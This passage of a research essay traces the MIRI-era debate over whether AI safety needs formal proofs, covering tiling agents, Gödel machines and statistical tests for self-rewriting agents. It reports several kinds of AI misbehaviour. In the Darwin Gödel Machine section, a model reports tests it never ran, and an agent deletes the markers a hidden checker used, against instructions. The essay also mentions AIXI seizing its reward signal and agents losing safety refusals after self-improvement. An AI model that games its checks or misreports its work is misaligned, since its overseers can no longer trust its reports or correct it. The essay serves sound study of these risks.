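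They were closer on which parts of a system need rigour. Amodei asked about a visual system that engineers had trained statistically and didn't understand in detail. Yudkowsky was willing to include it in a safe AI, provided its learning algorithm was well understood and it formed beliefs without making decisions. He would also accept a proof from any source except a hostile superintelligence that could break out of its confinement. He wanted rigour where the system modifies itself or chooses its policies, because a mistake there could permanently change its purpose. He was most alarmed by a program that generated random variations of its policies, kept whatever had worked best in the last thousand simulations, and used the result to decide how to rewrite itself.

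Steinhardt thought proofs were an extreme example of output one could accept without trusting its source. He said an AI could also use a black box that didn't provide proofs, as long as it didn't treat the answers as final. He doubted that a program that blindly repeated past successes would work well enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky said he would like to believe that, but that human brains work and are also a product of what worked in the past.

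Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others statistically, and add spare hardware. Steinhardt didn't think the comparison carried over to more complicated settings. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said. Amodei said everyone agreed that a general AI would be much harder to predict than a Mars rover. In his summary, Yudkowsky responded by trying harder for formal guarantees, while Steinhardt moved away from them and thought more statistically.

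Steinhardt accepted this summary, but Yudkowsky qualified it. He thought that first-order logic, the ordinary logic of mathematical proofs, was a bad fit for the outside world. He wanted an AI to reason about the world with probabilities and to prove theorems about that reasoning, not about the world itself. It might prove, for example, that a rewrite would be expected to improve its probabilistic reasoning, without each rewrite adding a new chance of error to its policies. In the list of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, Yudkowsky's position is that a safe AI needs lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent utility function. Steinhardt's is that statistical methods can be robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI.

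Amodei suggested that much depended on how easily people could inspect an AI's internal workings. Yudkowsky agreed that if the problem turned out easier than he expected, easy inspection would be the reason. Inspection would help directly with context change, since programmers who could see that their AI was pursuing smiles wouldn't have to infer its goal from 10,000 good results. But Yudkowsky feared that an AI's explanation of even one of its goals might run to five pages and might come from a process that was itself pursuing a goal.

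Karnofsky expected many opportunities for testing and discovery before anyone had to give a powerful AI a goal and let it run. Like Christiano, he would leave the hard problems until researchers had a more advanced AI to work with. Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast for this, and that an AI capable enough to help with those problems might not be safe to use. If Karnofsky was right, some of the trials that Yudkowsky thought impossible would become possible later, but they would still come before the largest context change.

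### Where the dispute was left

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser talked again on 21 January 2014, and MIRI (2014) published a paraphrased record. Steinhardt said it wasn't a "slam-dunk" that anyone needed to prove systems safe, but he didn't reject verification. He wanted more flexible and scalable methods, including ones that mix logic with probability. Muehlhauser asked whether he meant that a system might run out of computing time before it could prove a property and still be 95% confident that the property held. Steinhardt said he meant something like that.

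He thought the more serious gap was in the specifications. Researchers in program analysis were already fairly good at proving that a program met a formal requirement, but they had few ideas for writing requirements that matched what people intuitively want. He hoped to make progress by working up gradually from existing systems. Muehlhauser thought a strongly self-improving AI would be a different kind of problem, because nobody could simply test it, switch it off, adjust it and test it again.

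Muehlhauser suggested a compromise. Gerwin Klein had verified seL4, the small central part of an operating system, while the drivers and other software that run on top of it remained unverified. Muehlhauser thought that in a couple of decades engineers might be able to verify a core a few orders of magnitude larger and use it to make an AI's central decisions. The AI could use whatever methods worked for vision, movement and even much of its planning. Steinhardt still wanted to begin with the easier problems. Neither claimed to know how to specify what the verified core should value.

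## Whether MIRI's strategy depended on proving AI safe

Muehlhauser's small verified core was far more modest than the plan many critics thought MIRI had, which was to build an AI that was "provably friendly". (Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for a superhuman AI that would be good for people.) MIRI's staff denied having such a plan. The dispute is hard to settle because proof could have had any of three uses in their work:

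1. The designers prove, before they switch the AI on, that it will behave well in the world.
2. The AI proves that each rewrite of its own code preserves its goal, and uses other methods for most other things.
3. Researchers study imaginary agents that act on proofs in order to understand self-modification, and the design they eventually reach may contain no proofs.

If MIRI was counting on a proof of good behaviour, its plan would fail unless someone could define good behaviour in a formal language. If it was counting on an AI that proves its own rewrites safe, Löb's theorem directly threatened the plan. If proofs were only a research model, researchers might still learn something from the Löbian obstacle even if no real AI ever ran into it.

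### "Provably" in 2008

Muehlhauser collected Yudkowsky's uses of "provably" in a footnote to MIRI's October 2013 post on what proofs guarantee. In October 2008, Yudkowsky mentioned "provably correct Friendly AI" in a blog post without explaining the phrase, and a "Friendly AI that (provably correctly) self-improves" in a comment. That December, he described programmers who understand intelligence well enough to build a mind that modifies itself with "deterministic precision". It would make only changes that are "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic". He could see no other way to hit a target as narrow as Friendly AI.

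Two of these three passages are about rewrites, as his 2005 mailing-list comment had been. The other uses the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI". Computer scientists call a program correct if it meets its specification, so the phrase needn't mean an AI proved to be good for people, but a reader could easily take it that way.

In his 2006 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky presented proof as one way an AI might keep its goals stable. By December 2008, it was the only way he could see. He did allow for a weaker kind of proof, showing that a rewrite does no serious harm even if it isn't an improvement. For example, an AI might prove this about a rewrite that makes it slightly worse at recognising faces.

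Danielle Fong, a reader who argued with Yudkowsky online, doubted that an AI could make a billion upgrades with "deterministic guarantees of correctness". She accepted that someone could prove how a change affects one part in isolation, such as a new routine for arithmetic on enormous numbers or a huge associative memory. But that wouldn't show that the whole AI works better once the new part interacts with the rest of it and with an unpredictable environment. Her objection is strongest against the claim that every rewrite is an upgrade. An AI that only has to preserve its goal has less to prove, but it would still have to account for how its parts interact, because a new memory might supply different information to the code that interprets the goal.

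Muehlhauser could find no example of Yudkowsky using the exact phrase "provably friendly", though other people used it to describe his aim. Fox and Sotala, in their post on the institute's plan, expected that other projects would probably build advanced AI before "SI's own provably friendly AGI". (SI was the Singularity Institute, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) In the same passage, they doubted that 100% safety exists. In his reply explaining the danger of a billion rewrites, Yudkowsky told his critics that perfect safety was imaginary and wasn't the point of Friendly AI.

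### Three explanations from 2013

When Yudkowsky announced his paper with Herreshoff in June 2013, he wrote that its content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". They had used first-order logic because logicians had already developed convenient tools for making it refer to itself, not because it suited the outside world.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains why such an unrealistic model was worth studying by comparing it to a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a player could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. Repeating this would eventually settle the opening position. No real machine could do it, because chess has about 10⁴⁴ legal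 positions, and IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million a second, would have needed more than 10²⁸ years to look at each one once.

Yudkowsky argued that someone who can't describe a perfect chess player must be confused about the rules of chess or about what a chess program has to do, and has no hope of building a practical one. He thought that people who couldn't solve the simple problems in the paper were similarly far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He accepted that someone who can describe the perfect player is still a long way from building Deep Blue.

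The analogy works for chess partly because Deep Blue kept the main idea of the perfect player. It looked ahead as far as it could, estimated the value of the resulting positions, and worked backwards from those estimates. Nobody knows whether a safe self-modifying AI would similarly be a cut-down version of a proof-based agent. Yudkowsky said he couldn't be certain the analogy held, but that "every line of investigation has to start somewhere".

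Sinick thought this was a poor reason to choose one particular starting point, and he also doubted that the risk would stay constant over many rewrites. He could imagine a great many unrelated models of AI, and said MIRI would have to show that its own was more than one of, say, 10 billion equally likely candidates. He thought that until people knew more about what advanced AI would look like, MIRI would do more good by teaching people to reason better and by building a community that cared about global welfare.

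Yudkowsky replied that a formal model is useful even if it is wrong, because critics can then state precisely what is missing. His example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI let him explain exactly what he disliked about it, such as its tendency to seize control of its own reward signal. He said the tiling paper would have been worth the effort if someone listed five important properties that its agents lacked. The first four chapters, on Löb's theorem, were meant to make the idea of a tiling problem precise enough to introduce two harder problems, tiling with probabilities and tiling with limited computing power. The paper didn't solve either problem, even partially.

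He also wrote that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on Löb's theorem would bring anyone closer to Friendly AI, since people able to build one might resolve the difficulty as a side effect of something else. He clearly saw proofs as a research model here. But in the same post he thought that something like mathematical reasoning might be appropriate for some rewrites, so he hadn't given up on an AI that proves things about itself.

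Fallenstein combined the two views in the interview MIRI published that August. She said MIRI's researchers "certainly don't think" a realistic AI will find a mathematical proof that its actions lead to good outcomes. It would be uncertain about many things and would reason about them with probabilities. But she expected some parts of it to use logic, or something very like it, to check its own code. Logic would be one tool among several, and the AI wouldn't use it to reason about everyday objects such as chairs.

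Fallenstein suggested how an AI could manage this even though human engineers find verification so slow. Engineers usually understand intuitively why their system works, but they struggle to translate that understanding into a formal proof because the brain doesn't store it in anything like that form. Someone designing a mind from scratch could give it intuitions about code that translate easily into proofs. The AI might even do much of its thinking about code by working with proofs directly. Fallenstein was describing how a real AI might work, not only a toy model.

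She was much less confident that MIRI's current theorems would apply to such an AI, but she hoped they would lead to "insights that lead to insights" that would eventually help. Löb's theorem is one of several results in which self-reference limits what a formal system can do. Others include Tarski's theorem about truth and Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will run forever. Similar arguments apply to simple ways of reasoning with probabilities, so she doubted that the problem would disappear once agents stopped using pure logic. She was partly right, because the paradoxes return in Christiano's system and in logical induction, but a small loss of precision is enough to deal with them.

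Muehlhauser asked what precedent there was for research that might become useful only after several further discoveries, and mentioned Fermat's Last Theorem. In the 1980s mathematicians found that they might be able to prove it by proving another conjecture, and Andrew Wiles succeeded after about a decade of work. But unlike "goal stability under self-modification", Fermat's theorem had an exact statement from the beginning. Fallenstein agreed that MIRI's approach was unusual and risky, but she wanted to start anyway. Against the kind of delay that Sinick recommended, she argued that researchers who waited until they knew how advanced AI worked might not have enough time left before an intelligence explosion.

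In October 2013, Muehlhauser made the most demanding claim of the three, though most of his post warns readers not to expect too much from proof. Besides Rabin's cipher, he discussed Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on an early version of the RSA encryption system. The attack used the error messages that the system sent after failed attempts. Attackers have also broken ciphers by measuring a computer's power use or radiation, which security proofs usually leave out. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could build an AI that was "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because nobody could be certain that the specification covered everything people care about or that the proof had no mistakes. He added that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase.

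Yet he summarised MIRI's message on Friendly AI by saying that a system its designers had proved correct might work, and that one they hadn't proved correct "definitely won't work". By that summary, proof is necessary but not sufficient, which conflicts with both the idea that proof guarantees good behaviour and the idea that the final design might contain no proofs.

In a footnote to the sentence, Muehlhauser wrote that he didn't expect to have to verify an entire AGI, and that designers might verify only the top layer of control of a multi-layered system. This is consistent with Fallenstein's expectation that an AI would prove theorems about all its own parts, because people could verify a small core before running the AI, and the AI could check the rest later. But neither she nor Yudkowsky had claimed that year that every unproved design would fail. The wording may not have been Muehlhauser's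 alone, since he called it "our message" and thanked Yudkowsky for feedback on the post. Later that month, in the conversation with Steinhardt that MIRI published, Yudkowsky said he wanted proofs about an AI's reasoning and not about the outside world.

### Did the reasons change?

In an August 2014 LessWrong discussion of the best arguments against MIRI, one reader wrote that MIRI intended to make a provably friendly AI, and would therefore have to define friendliness exactly and then prove that the AI had it. The critic thought MIRI was unlikely to do either without error. Yet all of its published research seemed to be about formal proof, and none about testing, confinement, fail-safe mechanisms, several layers of defence or estimates of the probability of failure.

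Muehlhauser replied that as far as he knew, MIRI had never claimed to be working on provably friendly AI. He guessed that people heard "proof" and "Friendliness" in the same sentence and didn't read the papers. In what he called a simplified explanation, he said MIRI concentrated on logic because researchers could use it to build toy models and get some general insight into the problems of controlling an AGI. Testing and estimates of failure would need more knowledge of the finished system than anyone had.

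The critic, still unsatisfied, said that MIRI had originally studied proof because a self-improving AI could not be tested or confined and had to be "provably right on the first try". According to the critic, when others attacked that reason, MIRI said that its aim had always been to build toy models. The critic accepted that the new reason was better, but distrusted anyone who changed their reasons and found that they still supported the same work. Another commenter called this a "motte and bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

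The dates don't fit the charge well. Yudkowsky had published the chess analogy fourteen months earlier, and Fallenstein had called the proof-based agent a toy model in August 2013, so Muehlhauser hadn't invented this reason to answer the critic. The two reasons are also compatible, and Fallenstein held both at once. In 2008 Yudkowsky was describing what a finished AI would need, while in June 2013 he was explaining why researchers should study a particular model first.

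The old remarks by Yudkowsky quoted in support of the charge were also weak evidence, because none of them mentions proof. In one, he planned to finish the theory of self-modifying agents, build the AI and run it. In another, he thought that saving humanity might come down to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement". They suggest that he once expected a small team to build the decisive AI, and such a team might well get only one attempt. Muehlhauser asked where anyone at MIRI had said that an AI had to be provably right on the first try, and wrote that he had found no such statement by Yudkowsky at the link the critic gave.

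However, Muehlhauser's denial was too strong. After a reader sent him the passages from 2008, he added them to his footnote on 16 October 2014 and acknowledged that they could have contributed to the confusion. His own statement in October 2013 that an unproved AI "definitely won't work" must have contributed too. Anyone who had read it had good reason to be surprised, ten months later, to hear that logic was mainly useful for toy models. The critic's charge fits Muehlhauser's public explanations better than Yudkowsky's.

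Muehlhauser described a standard between proof and ordinary testing. He wanted a "sufficient guarantee" that an AI would stay friendly before anyone took an irreversible step. He thought this would probably require good solutions to several problems, including how to specify the AI's goals indirectly, how to keep them stable through rewrites and how the AI should make decisions. He didn't expect a definite proof. He pointed out that engineers who use formal methods on today's safety-critical software don't get definite proof of safety either, but that proofs about a system's internal properties still give them more confidence.

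Another commenter asked what he was comparing this with. The commenter argued that proof might be better than nothing but worse than informal methods, which would let people train an AI gradually and tell it to stop when it did something wrong, whereas a formal approach would fix the utility function from the beginning and prevent the designers from adjusting it later. Someone else suggested avoiding this by giving the AI a two-part goal, first to work out what its designers mean by studying simulated people and then to do it. The designers could try to prove each part safe separately, although the first would be very difficult.

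This objection also applies to an AI that proves its own rewrites safe, since it would preserve any mistake in its goal. The two-part goal would help only if the designers described the first part correctly.

Yudkowsky's statements from 2005 to 2008 suggest that he expected an AI to prove its own rewrites safe. In 2013 he and Fallenstein still thought this plausible, but they also used proofs as a simplified model. Muehlhauser treated proof as a requirement in October 2013 but emphasised its use as a simplified model in August 2014. None of them explicitly proposed to prove that an AI would behave well in the world. Yudkowsky came nearest, with an unexplained phrase in October 2008.

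### Hibbard on agents that need proofs

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who was also affiliated with MIRI, thought proof was the wrong foundation for an agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) argued that AI had recently succeeded because researchers had moved from logic to statistical learning. He cited work by Sunehag and Hutter, who found logical reasoning far less efficient than probabilistic methods for a system that interacts with the real world. In his view, an agent that insists on logical certainty becomes too inefficient to behave intelligently.

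He also called the certainty an illusion. An agent can prove a mathematical theorem without observing anything, but to prove that an action will achieve a goal in the world, it has to assume how likely different observations are and that its memory hasn't become corrupted. These assumptions are arbitrary, so a proof based on them is no more reliable than a statistical calculation based on them. He preferred to estimate an AI's probability of failure and minimize it.

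These are good objections to a proof that an AI will behave well in the world, but Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Muehlhauser had all accepted that such a proof was out of reach. The objections are weaker against proofs about code, which are possible even if the AI isn't built out of logic. For example, an agent can recognise faces by statistical methods and still prove that its recognition program never writes to the part of memory that holds its goal. The proof assumes that the hardware works, but it doesn't depend on what the faces look like.

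Hibbard also proposed a way round the Löbian obstacle. Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern systems that can describe infinitely many numbers. But according to a calculation by Lloyd that Hibbard uses, the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, with at most 2 to the power of 10¹²⁴ possible states over the next trillion years. Hibbard concluded that an agent doesn't need infinite sets to reason about its actions.

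A small finite system shows what he meant. Suppose the only numbers are 0, 1 and 2, and that counting starts again after 2, so that 2 + 1 = 0. To check whether every number *x* has some number *y* with *x* + *y* = 0, it's enough to calculate 0 + 0, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which all equal 0. A computer can settle any other statement about the system the same way, by replacing "for every number" with a list of three cases. Each statement is either true or false, and the system never proves both a statement and its negation.

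Gödel's argument doesn't apply directly to finite systems. It needs a statement about every possible proof, which a finite system can't express because it has only finitely many numbers for encoding proofs. Hibbard looked for a version of Gödel's theorems for finite systems and didn't find one.

But knowing that a finite system is consistent doesn't tell an agent how to approve its successor. There are too many possible states to check every case, and doing so would require the agent to examine everything its successor might do, which the Vingean principle says it can't. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent with limited resources may have to search for ordinary proofs instead and may fail to find the ones it needs. The agent would still need the soundness step, which is a statement about every proof its successor might find. Hibbard's finite system avoids Gödel's theorem because it can't express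 such statements, but this also makes it harder for the agent to state what it needs to know.

### Dewey's review of the research in 2017

By 2017 the debate was less about proof and more about the value of theory. Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI. That year he published an assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which covers four kinds of theory: how an agent should learn about a world that it is part of, how it should make decisions, how it should assign probabilities to logical facts it hasn't worked out, and how it can trust agents more powerful than itself. The last of these includes the work on tiling.

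Dewey and his colleagues spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for this research. The version they found most convincing was that people may be unable to intervene once some advanced AI systems become capable enough, and that even minor design mistakes could be catastrophic. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many such mistakes, so they should develop that account first. This argument includes no claim about an AI proving anything. Dewey compared the research to basic science, such as Faraday's and Maxwell's work on electricity, which produced important results that nobody could have predicted.

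He agreed that designers without a good account of what their AI was doing should be very worried. He doubted that MIRI's research would provide one, and he put numbers on his doubts:

- He gave about a 25% chance that the research would apply to early advanced AI. He knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to find, explain or fix a problem in it.
- He lowered this to about 20% because few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and their reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work.
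- He thought there was about a 75% chance that another approach, training AI to reason as people do, was more promising. That left about a 10% chance that MIRI's research would turn out to be very helpful.

Dewey didn't treat the reviews as conclusive, partly because some reviewers were impressed by individual papers. He was also fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was an important advance, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed this to social differences and poor communication. But he had discussed the agent design research at length with his own technical advisers, and he didn't think the advisers' doubts had the same cause.

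Dewey preferred to train a system to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve. Such a system could do something terrible only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It could also learn to notice unfamiliar situations, act cautiously and ask for guidance. Dewey relied here on Christiano, who thought that an AI didn't need to understand human preferences exactly. Christiano thought that even an AI with a vague understanding would know that people don't want it to kill them, and that it should ask them what to do without manipulating them. He pictured the right behaviour as surrounded by a "massive crater" of behaviour good enough to lead to it eventually.

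Yudkowsky wanted provable rewrites in 2008 because he thought the target was very narrow. If Christiano is right about the crater, an AI that starts near the target can correct itself with people's help, and small errors matter much less. Neither view is based on measurement. Dewey acknowledged that it might be much harder to keep an AI safe when it is far more powerful than people and uses learned rules of reasoning. He also expected that some failures wouldn't appear in earlier systems.

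Nate Soares, by then MIRI's director, replied that Dewey had described MIRI's reasons fairly well. He didn't think an AGI's code had to be bug-free or "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. If a design had a serious flaw, he thought the system most likely wouldn't work. The next most likely result was that its developers would see it was unsafe but wouldn't know how to fix it. He worried about decisions that look small early in a project but later make the system very hard to align with its operators' intentions.

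His example was the decision by the designers of the C programming language, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. A program that copies text without checking how long it is can then write over neighbouring memory, and attackers still exploit such mistakes. Soares hoped that a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty would help designers avoid choices like this, much as probability theory had helped people design learning programs.

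Soares's reply allows that a system may be worth running without a proof, which is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's 2013 statement that such a system "definitely won't work". MIRI now defended its research as a way to reduce confusion, which was also the purpose of the chess analogy. Another MIRI researcher said the typical question was how to achieve a given outcome if one had a certain capability, such as unlimited computing power, and Soares generally agreed.

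Dewey saw some value in supporting the research because few other people would fund it and he might be wrong. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

The technical work on tiling also moved away from proof-based agents. By 2025, Demski and colleagues were describing them as the case researchers had studied historically.

### The answer in 2025

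In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that nobody should build superhuman AI with anything like present methods. The book's website answers the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" with "No." It adds that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and that if it were possible, it probably wouldn't be worth the effort.

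The main reason is the gap between a mathematical model and the world, which Muehlhauser had illustrated with attacks on ciphers. The website quotes a 1921 lecture in which Einstein said that the laws of mathematics aren't certain as far as they refer to reality. Its modern example is an attack on computer memory called rowhammer. Suppose someone has correctly proved from a computer's circuit diagram, assuming ideal transistors, that a program can't change memory cell 2. The program may still be able to change it by rapidly switching cells 1 and 3, on either side of it, because real memory cells disturb their neighbours electrically.

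Rowhammer attacks are also a problem for proofs about code, which Yudkowsky once trusted because chips are nearly deterministic. Error correction works well against cosmic rays, but in a rowhammer attack the program itself causes the memory errors. Three machines running the same program could all develop the same errors, so a majority vote would give much less protection.

The website's answer rejects the idea of proving that an AI will behave well in the world, which Yudkowsky had never clearly proposed. It doesn't address whether an AI should try to prove its own rewrites safe. It also shows how much his and Soares's emphasis had changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined programmers who understood intelligence well enough to design a mind that could change itself precisely. According to the website, developers *grow* an AI, and its drives will probably be only loosely related to what they intended.

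*If Anyone Builds It* argues that developers who go ahead with their present knowledge will predictably fail, rather than face a small remaining risk that a proof might remove. It accepts that society should take some risks when they are justified. The website compares the developers' situation to a car heading for a cliff, in which the driver has to stop whether or not the seatbelts work.

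## Self-improving systems that test their rewrites instead of proving them

Engineers have built programs that rewrite their own code without proving anything about the result. These programs run each rewrite on test problems and use the score to decide what to do next. They derive from a design that required proof, published ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper.

### The Gödel machine

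*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with one routine that interacts with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method, and another that searches for proofs. The axioms for these proofs describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what its designers know about its surroundings, the rules of probability, and the utility function, which is typically the total reward the program can expect during the rest of its life.

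The search produces pairs, each consisting of a new program and a proof about it. The machine runs the new program if the proof ends in a statement of this form:

u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

Here *u* is expected utility under the machine's current utility function, accounting for the time it spends looking for proofs. The new program may then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

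This rule is stricter than it looks because the right-hand side already includes the value of every program the machine could still find by continuing to search. Schmidhuber's main theorem concludes that whenever the machine switches, switching is better than waiting for an alternative. He also allows a version with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine needs to prove only that a switch won't make things worse.

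The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistency isn't enough in general. Herreshoff's agents reason in consistent theories and still prove that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. A Gödel machine with axioms like these might prove a false statement about utility and switch to a worse program. Its axioms need to be sound, at least for comparing the utility of programs, and those about hardware and surroundings need to be true of the actual machine and its environment.

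Like the agent A1 in the register puzzle, a Gödel machine can act on a proof it has found without first proving that its axioms are sound. A problem arises when the new program will also rewrite itself. One of Schmidhuber's examples avoids this problem. The machine is in a long set-up phase, in a world where it could earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever over and over. It can prove that it should stop setting up and press the lever, because nothing it does afterwards depends on another proof.

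Another of Schmidhuber's examples is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. He thinks it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worth the short time it takes to make. But a faster searcher is useful mainly because it finds good rewrites sooner. To prove that those rewrites will be good, the machine would have to infer that whatever its axioms prove about them is true, which Löb's theorem prevents it from doing in general.

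Schmidhuber points out that a proof in favour of one rewrite takes into account all the later rewrites that follow from it, but this doesn't show that the machine can find such a proof. He accepts that, because of Gödel's theorem, the machine has to ignore good rewrites that it can't prove are good. This doesn't worry him, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". The Löbian obstacle makes that less reassuring, because designers who believe their axioms are sound can see that the faster searcher is an improvement even if the machine can't prove it.

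The search is also extremely slow. The first proof searcher tries every proof-writing program and gives each one a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search takes about 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proved that his search method is optimal except for a constant factor, but here that factor is 10²⁰. He expected the machine to speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to find at least one proof with the original one.

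### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave up on proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they think nobody can, in practice, prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each iteration has five steps:

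1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High-scoring agents with few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at benchmark problems and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten problems, and on more if it does well.
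5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent with a low score is therefore less likely to become a parent, but it remains eligible. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

The main runs lasted 80 iterations, and one of them took about two weeks. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned to replace specific text instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The gains also carried over to another language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original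 agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one 59.5%.

These tests are too coarse to detect rare faults. Even the best candidates were tested on only 200 SWE-bench problems, where a score of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The benchmarks also measure only coding. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, rewriting could make misalignment worse with each generation. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change, and saw no harmful behaviour.

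Zhang and colleagues did see one agent cheat, in a separate run of 150 iterations meant to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from inventing test results. The model sometimes claimed to have run a test and reported the result without using any tool. The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool, and a hidden checker looked for imitations of those markers in the model's own text. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two rewrites by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could then go on inventing results without the checker detecting them, because there were no markers to imitate. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code.

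Proof would not have prevented it. Removing the markers really did raise the score, so a Gödel machine with the score as its utility function could have made the same change with a valid proof. The fault was in the specification, as with the sorting program that always returns an empty list. The designers had also left part of the scoring system in code the agent could rewrite.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its archive or its method of choosing parents, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants.

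*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that if a system changes the procedure that selects its successors, its developers must recheck all their earlier guarantees. The new procedure may rank candidates differently or accept changes that the old one would have rejected. Fallenstein had the same worry about the code that evaluates rewrites.

### A budget for mistakes

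A benchmark score says nothing about the risk over a whole series of rewrites. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, designed a test that does limit this risk. The designers choose a number δ, the highest chance they will accept of *ever* adopting a rewrite that isn't an improvement. The system then compares each proposed version with the current one on the same fresh test problems. It adopts the *k*th proposal only if the evidence is so strong that a rewrite with no real benefit would pass with a probability of at most αₖ. One suitable choice is

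αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … adds up to 1. If δ is 5%, the first test has an error rate of at most 2.5% and the tenth at most about 0.05%. The chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below 5% however many rewrites the system considers. The errors don't have to be independent.

Sinick had hoped that the risk would fall with each rewrite. In this scheme the designers make it fall, and doing so is surprisingly cheap. Suppose a rewrite raises the average score by five percentage points, and the designers want a 90% chance of recognising the improvement. A formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simple version of the test leads to these figures:

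| Proposed rewrite | Permitted chance of error | Comparisons that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 9,500 |
| 80th | 0.0008% | 19,600 |
| Billionth | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 53,600 |

The billionth rewrite needs less than six times as many comparisons as the first. This supports Steinhardt's view that statistical methods can provide very high confidence without an impossible number of trials.

However, the guarantee covers only the average score under fixed conditions, so it doesn't rule out rare catastrophes or failures after a context change. Small improvements are also hard to confirm, since a gain of half a point takes a hundred times as many comparisons as a gain of five points. The guarantee also doesn't ensure progress, because a system that rejects every rewrite satisfies it.

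Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a program that estimates the areas under curves by dividing each curve into intervals. A rewrite changes the number of intervals. They simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposals and first let the program adopt any change that looked better on eight sample problems. At one of their two accuracy settings, it adopted at least one change that wasn't an improvement in 76.5% of the series. Their statistical test, with δ set at 5%, guarantees a rate of at most 5%.

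They also cite work by Feng and colleagues on medical prediction programs, which describes a gradual failure called "bio-creep". Suppose a regulator approves any update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the version before it. Each approval looks harmless, but after twenty of them the program could be twenty percentage points less accurate. Wu and colleagues avoid this by requiring each new version to be better than the current one.

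Their guarantee also depends on a protected layer, which contains the test data, the scoring program and the record of how much of the error budget the system has used. The system can't rewrite this layer, and its designers need a separate argument for any change to it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover systems such as Hyperagents if they can edit their own checks. A protected layer would have stopped the agent that removed the markers only if the designers had put the markers in it.

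Wu and colleagues describe SEA, a 2026 project that builds their error budget into a larger agent. An agent's rewrites can change the conditions it works under, and SEA includes no proof that the combination stays safe when that happens.

### How safety behaviour changes

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how self-improvement affects the safety of agents built on language models. The agents retrained their model, stored memories of past tasks, created tools, or reorganised the steps they followed.

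In two of their experiments, Shao and colleagues asked agents to write harmful code before and after a period of self-improvement on ordinary programming tasks. One agent, SE-Agent, summarised lessons from its earlier attempts and consulted them later. The other used AFlow, a program that searches for a better sequence of steps. The researchers then added a short instruction intended to repair the damage. For example, they told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references, not rules.

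| | Before | After self-improvement | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent, three rounds: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
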